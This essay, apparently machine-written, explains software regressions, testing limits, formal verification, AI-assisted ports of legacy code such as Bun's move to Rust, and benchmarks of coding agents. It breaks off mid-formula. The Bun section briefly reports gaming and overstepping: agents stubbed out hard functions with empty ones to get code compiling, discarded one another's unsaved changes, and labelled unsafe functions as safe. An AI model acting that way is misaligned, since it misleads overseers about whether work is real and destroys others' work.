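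Next, the company runs the old and new routines on copies of last month's bills and compares the results. The old routine charged 50 cents to a customer who owed $96 for 10 days, because it rounded 4.8 cents a day up to 5. The new routine charges 48 cents. Nobody had to predict this problem, since the old routine supplied the expected answers. But a comparison covers only the inputs that the company tries and the outputs that it compares. Last month's bills included no disaster, so this comparison didn't test how the new routine handles one.

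After restoring the daily rounding, the company releases the new version to 1% of its million customers. A staged release can reveal problems that depend on real conditions, such as heavy traffic or an unusual phone, but it often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that it affects nobody in a group of 10,000. A staged release also misses faults that nobody notices, such as a small overcharge.

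If something goes wrong, the company can roll back the release, returning to the old version. Rollback reduces L, the cost of a regression, by shortening the time that a fault does harm, but it does not detect faults and cannot undo bills that customers have already paid. In this example, no check detects that the disaster rule is missing, and the company finds out months later, when it charges late fees to people whose homes have flooded.

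### Why full coverage is not enough

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts the lines that run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so a yes-or-no condition is fully covered only when the tests produce both outcomes.

The $100 test runs every line of the new late-fee routine, so it achieves full coverage but misses both the rounding error and the forgotten rule. A line that works with one balance may fail with another. Coverage of the new code cannot reveal a missing rule, because the code has no line for that rule that the tests could skip. Coverage of the old code is more useful here, since it would show that no test had ever triggered the disaster rule.

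Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests cannot find a mistake in code they never run.

### Testing a translation from COBOL to Java

Comparing outputs is especially useful for legacy code, where the old program may be the only full record of what the new one should do, but it is hard to find inputs that exercise enough of the code. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that American Express researchers developed for this. A rule-based program translates the COBOL into Java, and both versions run on the same inputs, with stand-ins for databases and other outside systems.

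Six search algorithms look for inputs that reach new branches of the COBOL program. In the researchers' trials, all six got stuck at about the same coverage. An AI agent then proposes changing both versions to open a blocked path, for instance by overriding what the stand-in database returns. The system keeps the change only if coverage rises and the two versions still agree, and then the search resumes.

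The method reached 96.8% branch coverage on an open-source program of 430 lines, 74.0% on another of 924 lines, and 91.90% on an internal program of 4,114 lines that resembles the company's production software. The paper's abstract describes coverage of both open-source programs as nearly complete, which overstates the 74.0% result.

The Java version of the internal program matched the COBOL in all 166 test runs, but only after repairs. Whenever the versions disagreed, the agent proposed corrections to the translator or the stand-ins, so the figure does not measure how often a translation is right the first time. Also, 105 of the runs came from the phase in which the agent altered both versions, and some of those may test situations that could never arise in real use.

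A follow-up in October, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), tested how many mistakes such a comparison would miss. The researchers generated 849 test cases for a program of 33,429 lines, covering 78.1% of its branches. After 61 repairs to the Java version, it agreed with the COBOL version on every case. The researchers then put 450 deliberate mistakes into the Java version, one at a time, and ran the tests again. The tests detected only 47.6% of the mistakes.

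Some of the mistakes were in code that the tests never ran. But even among the 379 that the tests did reach, they detected only 54%, and the rate depended heavily on the type of mistake:

| Deliberate mistake | Reached by tests | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted an instruction to write a record | 43 | 100% |
| Deleted a call to another part of the program | 40 | 100% |
| Reversed a condition | 42 | 93% |
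| Deleted an assignment of a value | 38 | 68% |
| Read the wrong position in a table, off by one | 37 | 30% |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0% |

A missing step usually changes the result for any input, while a rounding mistake changes it only for certain amounts. The researchers examined 32 of the undetected mistakes and found that detecting 26 of them would have required inputs that the tests did not include. The other six did not change the program's behavior, so the tests correctly passed.

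The comparison also covered only runs that ended successfully, so it did not test error handling, and for some files it checked that the program had written something without checking the contents. Still, running all 849 cases on both versions took about 12 minutes, so this is a quick way to find missing steps. The researchers plan to add inputs near rounding boundaries, which would probably catch many of the remaining mistakes.

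### Knowing the right answer

If the old and new versions give different results, somebody still has to decide which is right. In the late-fee example, the two-cent difference could be a regression or the correction of an old mistake. Like the tests Feathers recommends for old code, Ferenczi and Docherty's method treats the existing behavior as correct, bugs included, so it cannot show that either program does what its owner wants.

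An automatic tool can search any code for crashes and for reads of memory that doesn't belong to the program, because hardly any program should do either. To detect a wrong late fee, the tool would have to know how the program is supposed to calculate the fee. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for violations of a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

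Programmers can get around part of the problem by testing a general property instead of exact answers. For example, they can check that a sorting routine never puts a larger number before a smaller one in a thousand random lists, without knowing the correct order of each list. Maaz and colleagues built an AI agent that infers such properties from a program's code and documentation, then searches for inputs that violate them. It produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and found that 56% were valid. In NumPy, a library for numerical work, the agent found a function that should produce only positive random numbers but sometimes returned negative ones.

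The agent also reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes gave a day that was not a Sunday. The package's maintainers explained that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars, though it looks like an obvious bug. Only people who knew the purpose of the code could tell whether it was one.

### Why no tool can compare every pair of programs

No tool can determine, for every change to a program, whether the old and new routines behave alike on every input. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

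Suppose somebody had a tool that could compare any two programs. To find out whether a program A stops on an input i, they could write two more programs:

- P takes a number n and returns n².
- Q takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns n².

Q gives the same answers as P if A stops, and never gives an answer if A runs forever. The tool would therefore determine whether A stops by comparing P and Q. Turing proved that no procedure can always do that, so the tool cannot exist.

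Henry Rice generalized this argument in 1951. Rice's theorem holds that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The theorem still allows a tool that handles many pairs of programs and answers "don't know" for the rest. Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle somebody could compare two routines by trying every possible input, but in practice this is infeasible for all but tiny routines. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

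### What a formal proof establishes

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program should do, and then proves that the program meets it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof has to work for only one program. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that testing makes "exists" claims and verification makes "forall" claims. The $100 test shows that the fee is right for one balance. Anyone trying to prove that the two late-fee routines always agree would get stuck on the rounding and the disaster rule.

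The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that building seL4 took about two person-years and verifying it took about 20. Few owners would put that much work into verifying their software.

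AI has made proofs much easier to write. A separate program called a proof checker checks every step, so people don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed it random data to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned each fuzz test into a theorem stating that the test never fails,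 and Claude wrote the proof, which was typically about 600,000 lines long. Claude found hundreds of real bugs, and when it found one, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version.

The cost is far lower than seL4's, but the new theorems also prove less. The seL4 proof covers everything the specification requires of the kernel. Most of the new theorems establish little more than that a test program does not crash, though some go further and prove, for example, that decompressing compressed data returns the original. They cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they apply to a mathematical model of a single-threaded Linux program on a RISC-V processor.

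Lim and colleagues show how much such a theorem can leave out. In their invented example, a library lets other programs open a stream of data, read from it and close it. Its read function limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. If a program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the theorem that it never crashes is true even though the library has a dangerous bug. Lim and colleagues have published broader tests for 29 libraries, which try every permitted order of calls. Proving that these tests never crash is harder, and they are offered as open challenges.

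Other proofs go well beyond crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. A computer can check the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. But they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to get right.

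### Proving the wrong thing

A proof establishes that a program has the stated property, within the model of the computer that the proof uses, but not that the property was the right one to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system specified that x was a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable.

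Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it needs. But they cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The computer accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

Bugs can also be in the software around a verified program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran such a program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, and the two bugs it did find were outside what the proofs covered.

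### Which regressions are now cheap to exclude

Crashes and memory errors in self-contained libraries have become much easier to rule out, at least for the uses that somebody has modeled. Mistakes in optimizing a program have also become much easier to rule out when its whole output is easy to specify. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had AI agents write the fastest known program for a children's counting game, in 1,053 lines of machine-level code. A single theorem covers every byte it prints. For a change like this, p is close to zero even though the code is hard to read.

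Most business software has no such specification. For refactoring and optimization, the owner can use the old program as the specification and require the new one to behave the same way. That requirement would have preserved the disaster rule even if nobody remembered it. However, somebody still has to choose which behavior must stay the same, since an optimization is supposed to change at least the running time. By Hyrum's law, users may rely on behavior that nobody thought to include, so a change can be proved correct and still break their programs.

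The old program is less help when its behavior is supposed to change, such as when Congress changes a benefit. The owner then has to specify both the new rule and everything that should stay the same, including exceptions that nobody has written down. AI can easily write the tests and proofs once somebody has done this. But it cannot reliably recover a purpose that neither the code nor any document records, so regressions that violate unwritten requirements are still hard to rule out.

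## Replacing an old system instead of repairing it

An owner who keeps running into unwritten requirements may decide to replace an old program instead of repairing it. Replacement makes most sense if programs wear out as people change them, and Robin Hanson thinks they do. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the more a system has adapted to its circumstances, the more fragile it tends to become and the harder it is to adapt again. He calls this rot, and sees it in product designs, species and brains as well as in software.

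### Do programs wear out?

Programmers usually use "bit rot" to describe software that fails because nobody updates it, such as an old application that won't run on a new version of Windows. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire uses the term this way in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*. Hanson thinks nearly the opposite, that the updates themselves do the damage.

Lemire objected in 2015 that some of the most heavily updated programs are also the most flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel for one type of PC, and it now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android. The name of Apache, a widely used web server, is a pun on how often programmers have patched it. Java programmers still use a set of functions from 1998 or earlier, which Lemire thinks has become more flexible with each update. He attributes much of this flexibility to modularity, which lets programmers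 fix a phone's sound while ignoring nearly everything but the sound driver.

Hanson's answer, almost a year later, distinguishes architecture from content. Content is the part of a system that people can easily change or add to without changing the rest. Architecture is everything else, though Hanson accepts that the difference is one of degree. A new driver for Linux is content, while the way the kernel divides memory among programs is closer to architecture, because so much other code relies on it. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder it is to change. Hanson thinks Lemire's examples lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change. When people need a different architecture, they mostly have to start again.

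Linux fits this answer fairly well, since most of the code Godfrey and Tu measured was drivers. But the answer also makes rot hard to refute, because Hanson can always attribute a program's continued flexibility to a well-matched architecture. For a fair test, somebody would have to say in advance which parts are architecture and then measure whether they become harder to change. Lemire asked for something similar, a measure of "software age" that rises faster in heavily developed programs than in neglected ones. He expects the reverse, but his comparison would be biased too, because people tend to keep developing programs that are already good.

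A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that Hanson's argument combines two different problems. Programmers can spoil a good design by altering it to suit particular features, or the design may never have suited what people now want from it. Writing one routine that works for every type of data is awkward in the language C, for example, because its designers didn't plan for such routines, not because later programmers spoiled it. The commenter put Oracle, an old database that some companies have replaced, in the second category. Lemire had noted that its developers did not design it to run on thousands of servers.

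Owners can keep a system from deteriorating by maintaining it carefully, but maintenance won't make its design suit a purpose it was never meant for.

### Why programmers distrusted rewrites

Even when a design no longer fits, most experienced programmers have advised against starting again. Joel Spolsky made the best-known case in an April 2000 essay, *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*. He was writing about Netscape, which had thrown away its web browser's code and gone almost three years without a major release. Spolsky argued that old code looks messy partly because it contains years of small fixes for problems that people ran into, and that a team loses all of those fixes when it starts again.

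The old program also keeps changing while the team works. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical rewrite that a team expects to take nine months. After nine months, about six months of work remain because other programmers have added features to the old program that the new one also needs. The team still isn't finished after 15 months, and the project can end up taking more than two years.

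A simple model gives about the same result. Suppose the rewrite would take T months if nobody touched the old program, and each month of work on the old program adds a months to the rewrite. Catching up takes another aT months, during which more changes arrive, so the total follows the same formula as faulty repairs:

T / (1 − a)

Suppose a rewrite starts with nine months of work, and changes to the old program during that time add another six. If changes keep adding work at that rate, two-thirds of a month for every month of rewriting, the rewrite takes 27 months in total. If they add a month or more of work for every month of rewriting, the rewrite never catches up. The owner can forbid changes to the old program, but then its users have to wait for every improvement.

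*My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get* (Willison, 2026) describes how such projects end. The programmers maintaining the old system know it will soon be obsolete, so they do the minimum and its technical debt grows. The new team starts fast and then discovers that nobody fully understands what the old system does. After months or years without results, managers insist on a release, and the new system takes over a few functions while the old one handles the rest. If the company then loses patience, it has to staff two systems instead of one. This is one programmer's experience, and people may remember failed rewrites better than successful ones, but it resembles the tax service's long attempt to replace its master file.

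Willison recommends adding as many automated tests as possible to the old system and then refactoring it piece by piece. An owner can also replace one part at a time while the rest keeps running. This limits the damage if the plan fails, but the old and new parts have to work together. The developers of Ladybird, a web browser written in C++, tried this with the Swift language in 2024, and Ladybird (2026) reported in February that they had removed all the Swift code. Kling (2026) writes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that Swift never worked well enough with C++ and had limited support outside Apple's products.

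### How agents ported Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) cited Spolsky's rule as something everyone knows, then wrote that coding agents had changed the tradeoffs. Willison was discussing the port, or translation, of Bun to the programming language Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. They kept finding places where Bun used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects most mistakes of the first two kinds, and the language releases most memory automatically.

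Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that translating them by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed other bugs. Sumner, who created Bun, did it in 11 days in May 2026 with agents running an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model, so he has an interest in the port looking good. The steps were roughly these:

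1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours deciding how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down.
2. Agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of stored data, which Rust programmers often have to state explicitly.
3. As a trial, agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files.
4. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. One agent wrote each piece of Rust, at least two others looked for mistakes, and then an agent made corrections.
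5. The result did not compile. Agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors and fixed them.
6. Agents got simple commands to run, and then fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found a bug that the compiler had accepted. Bun handed a piece of memory to another library and then released it immediately, although the library would still use it and later release it again.

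When agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, they ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

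The work done before the new code replaced the old in Bun's main version would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, excluding Sumner's own time and all the later checking. The speed probably mattered more than the price, because other programmers can add very little to the old program in 11 days, which leaves a team few changes to reproduce in the new one.

### The regressions and the dispute over testing

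By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig added a file to a list and checked that it was in the right position. The Rust version put both steps inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the released program never added the file to the list, although it worked in the debugging version.

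Another regression combined a new mistake with an old one. An agent had replaced the Zig code's value of 2,048 with a temporary 64, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where hardly anyone had reached it.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to relying on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust if it had missed so many in the Zig code.

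Kelley is right that passing the test suite could not rule out regressions, and 19 followed. But a port needs less from its tests than he implies, because they only have to find differences between the two versions, not every old bug. Bun's suite makes over a million individual checks, and it could run on both versions because it is written in a third language, TypeScript. Calling the code unreviewed is accurate only if AI reviewers don't count, though Sumner read only part of it himself.

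The port seems to have worked well since then. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The first stable release followed on August 20, according to Willison (2026). The team had Claude do 11 rounds of security review and ran Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret text, on random input 100 billion times. The random tests led to about 15 proposed fixes.

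heise's *AI Porting* reported complaints from the time of the merge that the team had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but this doesn't address whether the team changed any. Some changes were probably legitimate. One test required Bun to give an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

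The other complaint was about "unsafe" blocks, where Rust lets programmers do things with memory that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. Sumner replies that 78% of them are a single line, usually where Bun uses a library written in C or C++, and that the share of unsafe code should fall as the team tidies the code. A commenter on Hacker News noted that the agents had also labeled some unsafe functions as safe, which is worse because it hides the danger. The commenter thought this was acceptable during a port but not in a release.

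Kelley and Sumner also disagree about why Bun had so many memory bugs. Kelley blames years of adding features quickly without removing bugs and technical debt. Sumner thinks Zig was a poor fit because Bun mixes memory that JavaScript manages automatically with memory that programmers manage by hand. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has put as much effort into improving the Zig code as went into replacing it. Kelley has a good case on speed. Sumner attributes a 2% to 5% gain to optimizing code across languages, and Kelley points out that Zig had always supported this.

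### A reference to compare against

Kling, who founded Ladybird, used agents for a smaller port with a stricter check. They translated the part of the browser's JavaScript engine that turns a web page's code into simpler instructions called bytecode. The port took two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling estimates that the work would have taken him several months by hand. He required the Rust version's bytecode to be byte-for-byte identical to the C++ version's. Over 65,000 tests showed no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every piece of JavaScript they processed.

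This is stronger evidence than a test suite alone, because real web pages contain cases that no tester thought of. But requiring identical bytecode severely limits what the new code can improve, because the Rust version must even assign temporary storage the same way the C++ version does. Kling accepts that the Rust code reads like translated C++ and plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the original. He is also replacing the browser gradually. Most development continues in C++, and the team will port other parts when they are ready.

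A European energy operator wanted to move a simulator of underground reservoirs, 40,000 lines in a 1977 version of Fortran, to C++. The French AI company Mistral had no tests to start from. Its *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the team first added instructions to the Fortran program to save its data at points the operator's engineers considered critical. They could then load the same data into a C++ module and check that it produced the same numbers, such as a gas density of 42.71834.

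Even with this check, the migration took three attempts. In the first, one agent translated each Fortran routine by itself. The new program worked but kept the structure of the Fortran original, with the same data shared across the whole program. In the second, agents with separate jobs (planning, coding, testing and reviewing) wrote much better code but stalled on bugs they couldn't fix. The third added a human operator who could help when the agents got stuck. Sfiligoi (2026) similarly found language models inadequate by themselves for moving a physics program of about 60,000 lines from Fortran to C++, a project that took a few months.

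A fourth project shows that agents can also change a program's structure. Anthropic (2026) reports that Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its teams, had agents redesign an internal Python tool as 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger discarded the first two complete attempts. The agents compared the old and new versions on seven realistic tasks.

| Port | What had to match | Structure of the new code |
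|---|---|---|
| Bun | Results of the existing test suite | Same as the old |
| Ladybird | Every byte of the engine's output | Same, down to small details |
| Mistral's simulator | Numbers at chosen points in the calculation | Reorganized |
| Krieger's tool | Results of seven tasks, then further tests | Redesigned |

All four teams could check the new program against the old one. Good tests made this easier, but a team without them can build a comparison as long as the old program still runs. Comparing internal details catches more mistakes but forces the new program to work like the old one. Comparing only final results allows more redesign but misses more regressions. Anthropic recommends first running the comparison on deliberately broken code to make sure the comparison fails. That is good advice, because the COBOL comparison at American Express missed many deliberate mistakes.

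The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that people underrate the Bun port when they dismiss it because the agents had a working program to compare against. This seems right, since most owners of legacy code have one too. But a comparison is less reassuring when mistakes are expensive. The Social Security Administration has about 112 times as many lines of COBOL as Bun had of Zig. At Bun's rates, translating them would cost about $18 million and introduce about 2,100 regressions. If each regression cost $1 million, together they would cost over $2 billion, more than 100 times the cost of the translation.

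This is a very crude estimate. The number of regressions could be much higher, because few old systems have tests as good as Bun's. It could be much lower if the agency ran both versions on the same claims for a year and paid people only what the old system calculated. Either way, agents have removed most of the labor cost of a rewrite but much less of the risk.

### What a faithful port leaves unimproved

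A port that keeps the old architecture also keeps most of its flaws. In his announcement of the merge, reposted on Bubbles, Sumner described Bun as having "the same architecture, the same data structures". Jiacai Liu (2026) argues that the Rust version therefore still has a structure shaped by Zig. Slow algorithms, duplicated functions and dead code generally survive such a translation. Agents translating Knight Capital's software faithfully, for example, would have copied the unused Power Peg code.

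A port also doesn't restore lost knowledge. Sumner expects anyone who understood the Zig code to understand the Rust, which helps a team that still has its original programmers. An owner whose programmers have all retired would get a newer program that is just as hard to understand. Mistral's team addressed part of this problem by having over a hundred agents document the Fortran code before the migration, using old manuals and comments. This could not recover reasons that nobody had written down.

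The larger improvements to Bun came from redesigning parts of it. According to Bun's notes for version 1.4, a small idle server uses a fifth as much processor time as before, mainly because of changes to how Bun allocates memory and clears out unused data. Web servers running on version 1.4 use 13% to 48% less memory.

The port may still have made such work safer. The team had tried to fix several memory leaks in the Zig code, but did not merge the fix because they weren't confident in it. Rust releases memory automatically, so they went ahead after the port. A program that builds the same project 2,000 times now uses 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. In terms of the decision rule, the translation saved little by itself but reduced p for later changes.

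The ports also complicate Hanson's distinction between architecture and content. Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun, which made it architecture. Agents changed the language in 11 days and left nearly everything else alone, so it now looks more like content. If agents can also redesign whole programs as cheaply as they did Krieger's, rot will matter less, because owners can afford to start again. But Krieger's program was an internal tool whose users could report mistakes to its author. Owners of benefit systems would need much better evidence before they trusted a redesign.

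## AI agents that maintain code through many changes

A team ports a program once, but coding agents that maintain it will change it hundreds of times, with each change building on their earlier work. Most benchmarks can't measure how well agents handle this, because every task starts from code that people wrote. SWE-bench, the best known, gives an agent a copy of a real project and a description of a problem. After testing the agent's solution, it discards that solution and starts the next task from the human developers' version.

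*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches Python code and must later also search JavaScript and C++. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool may pass all the tests for the first version, but it will have to rewrite much of the tool for the second. If a benchmark replaces the agent's code with a human programmer's more flexible design before the second task, the agent avoids that rewrite.

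In 2026, several research groups had agents keep working on their own code, and the agents did much worse. But a low score on a later task could also mean that the task was hard.

### One task, two starting points

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate these explanations. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each consisting of three real changes from a project's history, such as a bug fix or a new feature, in their original order. The agent gets a short instruction for each change and never sees the tests.

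The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code, which includes their solutions to the earlier tasks, and once starting from its own code. The instruction, model and tests are the same, so apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the starting code. Pan and colleagues also checked that the developers' changes had kept the tests for earlier tasks passing, except where a later change deliberately made a test obsolete.

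The experiment used five scaffolds, including Claude Code, with each of two models and produced 1,996 pairs of runs. On average, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks when they started from the developers' code and 40% when they started from their own, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. All ten combinations of scaffold and model did worse on their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

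The gap was 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. The best combination completed all three tasks with everything working in only 24% of episodes.

### Bad structure or broken behavior

An agent's code could cause trouble later because it doesn't work, or because it works but is badly organized. To separate these causes, Pan and colleagues divided the later tasks by whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests before it started each one.

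| Agent's own code at the start | Tasks | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passed, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

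In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed earlier tests. Agents almost never fixed these failures, partly because of the setup, in which nobody told them about the failures. But the failures also made agents worse at the new task.

In one case, an agent worked on a program that reads lists of changes between files. The first task was to let the program read such a list from a piece of text. The agent split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the tests. The next task needed the same ability in another part of the program, and the agent copied its faulty method. When the agent started from the developers' code instead, it used their method and passed.

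Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that earlier changes had already solved and a few that they could not check, and found that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This almost rules out a disadvantage when all the tests count. For the new task alone, however, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so bad structure may still have modestly hurt performance.

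Broken behavior therefore seems to have done much more harm than bad structure. But many of the failures were not regressions, because the feature had never worked. In 28% of the cases with failures, the agent had made no valid change on the previous task. In another 26%, the tests depended on something that was missing or had a different form, so the agent may have built part of the feature in a way the tests could not detect. Where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was 4.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

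Structure may still be important. Half of the projects had no more than 1,744 lines of Python, and the typical developer's change affected 17 lines in one file. An agent can read all of a program that size, so a confusing design hinders it little. Three tasks may also be too few for bad design to accumulate. The cases where the earlier tests passed were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54% of them and only 24% of the others. Structure might matter more on hard tasks.

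One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how code can pass its tests and still cause failures in later tasks. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped the name of a common command. The developers had made the old name work throughout the module. The agent replaced it only in the function that the task used, and its version passed the tests for the first two tasks. But other code in the project relied on the old name, and 8 of the 10 tests failed on the third task.

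The two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also not among the strongest by late 2026. Better models would presumably leave fewer failures behind.

### Longer sequences of changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much bigger tasks and more of them. It grouped the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a set of related changes with one goal. An agent had to complete all of a project's milestones, between 9 and 23, in the same copy of the code. The best score was 38%, compared with over 80% when agents started each milestone from the developers' code.

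These scores are not pass rates, although the summary of the same study under its conference title, *EvoClaw*, describes them as the share of tasks solved. They combine two quantities. Recall is the share of the tests for new functions that the agent gets to pass. Precision falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

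A typical milestone has about 17 tests for new functions and 6,218 for existing ones. Suppose an agent passes all 17 but breaks 30 of the tests for existing functions. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/48, or 37.5%, and its score is about 55%. Breaking fewer than 0.5% of the existing tests has nearly halved the score. The penalty is severe, but users who rely on the broken functions might think it fair.

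The share of milestones with every test passing was much lower, at 13% for the best model, and most of those came early in a project. Agents kept adding new functions at a nearly steady rate as regressions accumulated. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on milestones attempted separately and 21% when it worked through them in sequence.

Deng and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer Claude models did clearly better than their predecessors, so 38% probably understates what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

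*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents avoid regressions. It uses 100 stretches of development from 68 Python projects, with each stretch covering an average of 233 days and 71 commits. One agent examines the tests that the old version fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

The main score measures progress toward the developers' later version. If the old version passes 60 tests and the later one passes 100, an agent whose code passes 80 closes half the gap and gets 0.5 for that round. If its code passes only 45, it loses a quarter of the original 60 and gets −0.25. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, which rewards code that remains easy to extend. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

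The models were much less successful at avoiding regressions. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking any test that had passed before, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. If the risk of a regression is the same in every round, a model that avoids regressions in 25% of 20-round tasks has about a 7% chance of causing one in each round. The chance per round is higher if the model needs fewer rounds.

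This is more than the roughly 2% for people's refactoring commits, but the comparison is unfair to the agents because a round can include five requirements and their instructions prohibited running tests. An agent that broke something could find out only from the next round's requirements. In ordinary work it would run the tests after a change and fix what it had broken, as the agents that ported Bun did. *SWE-CI* mostly shows how often agents make mistakes when they can't run tests.

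### Does the code itself get worse?

*SlopCodeBench* measures the code as well as the results. It has 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. For each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it through three to eight steps. The agent can't see the tests and isn't given an internal design to follow.

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. To calculate it, they give each function a weight of

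C × √L

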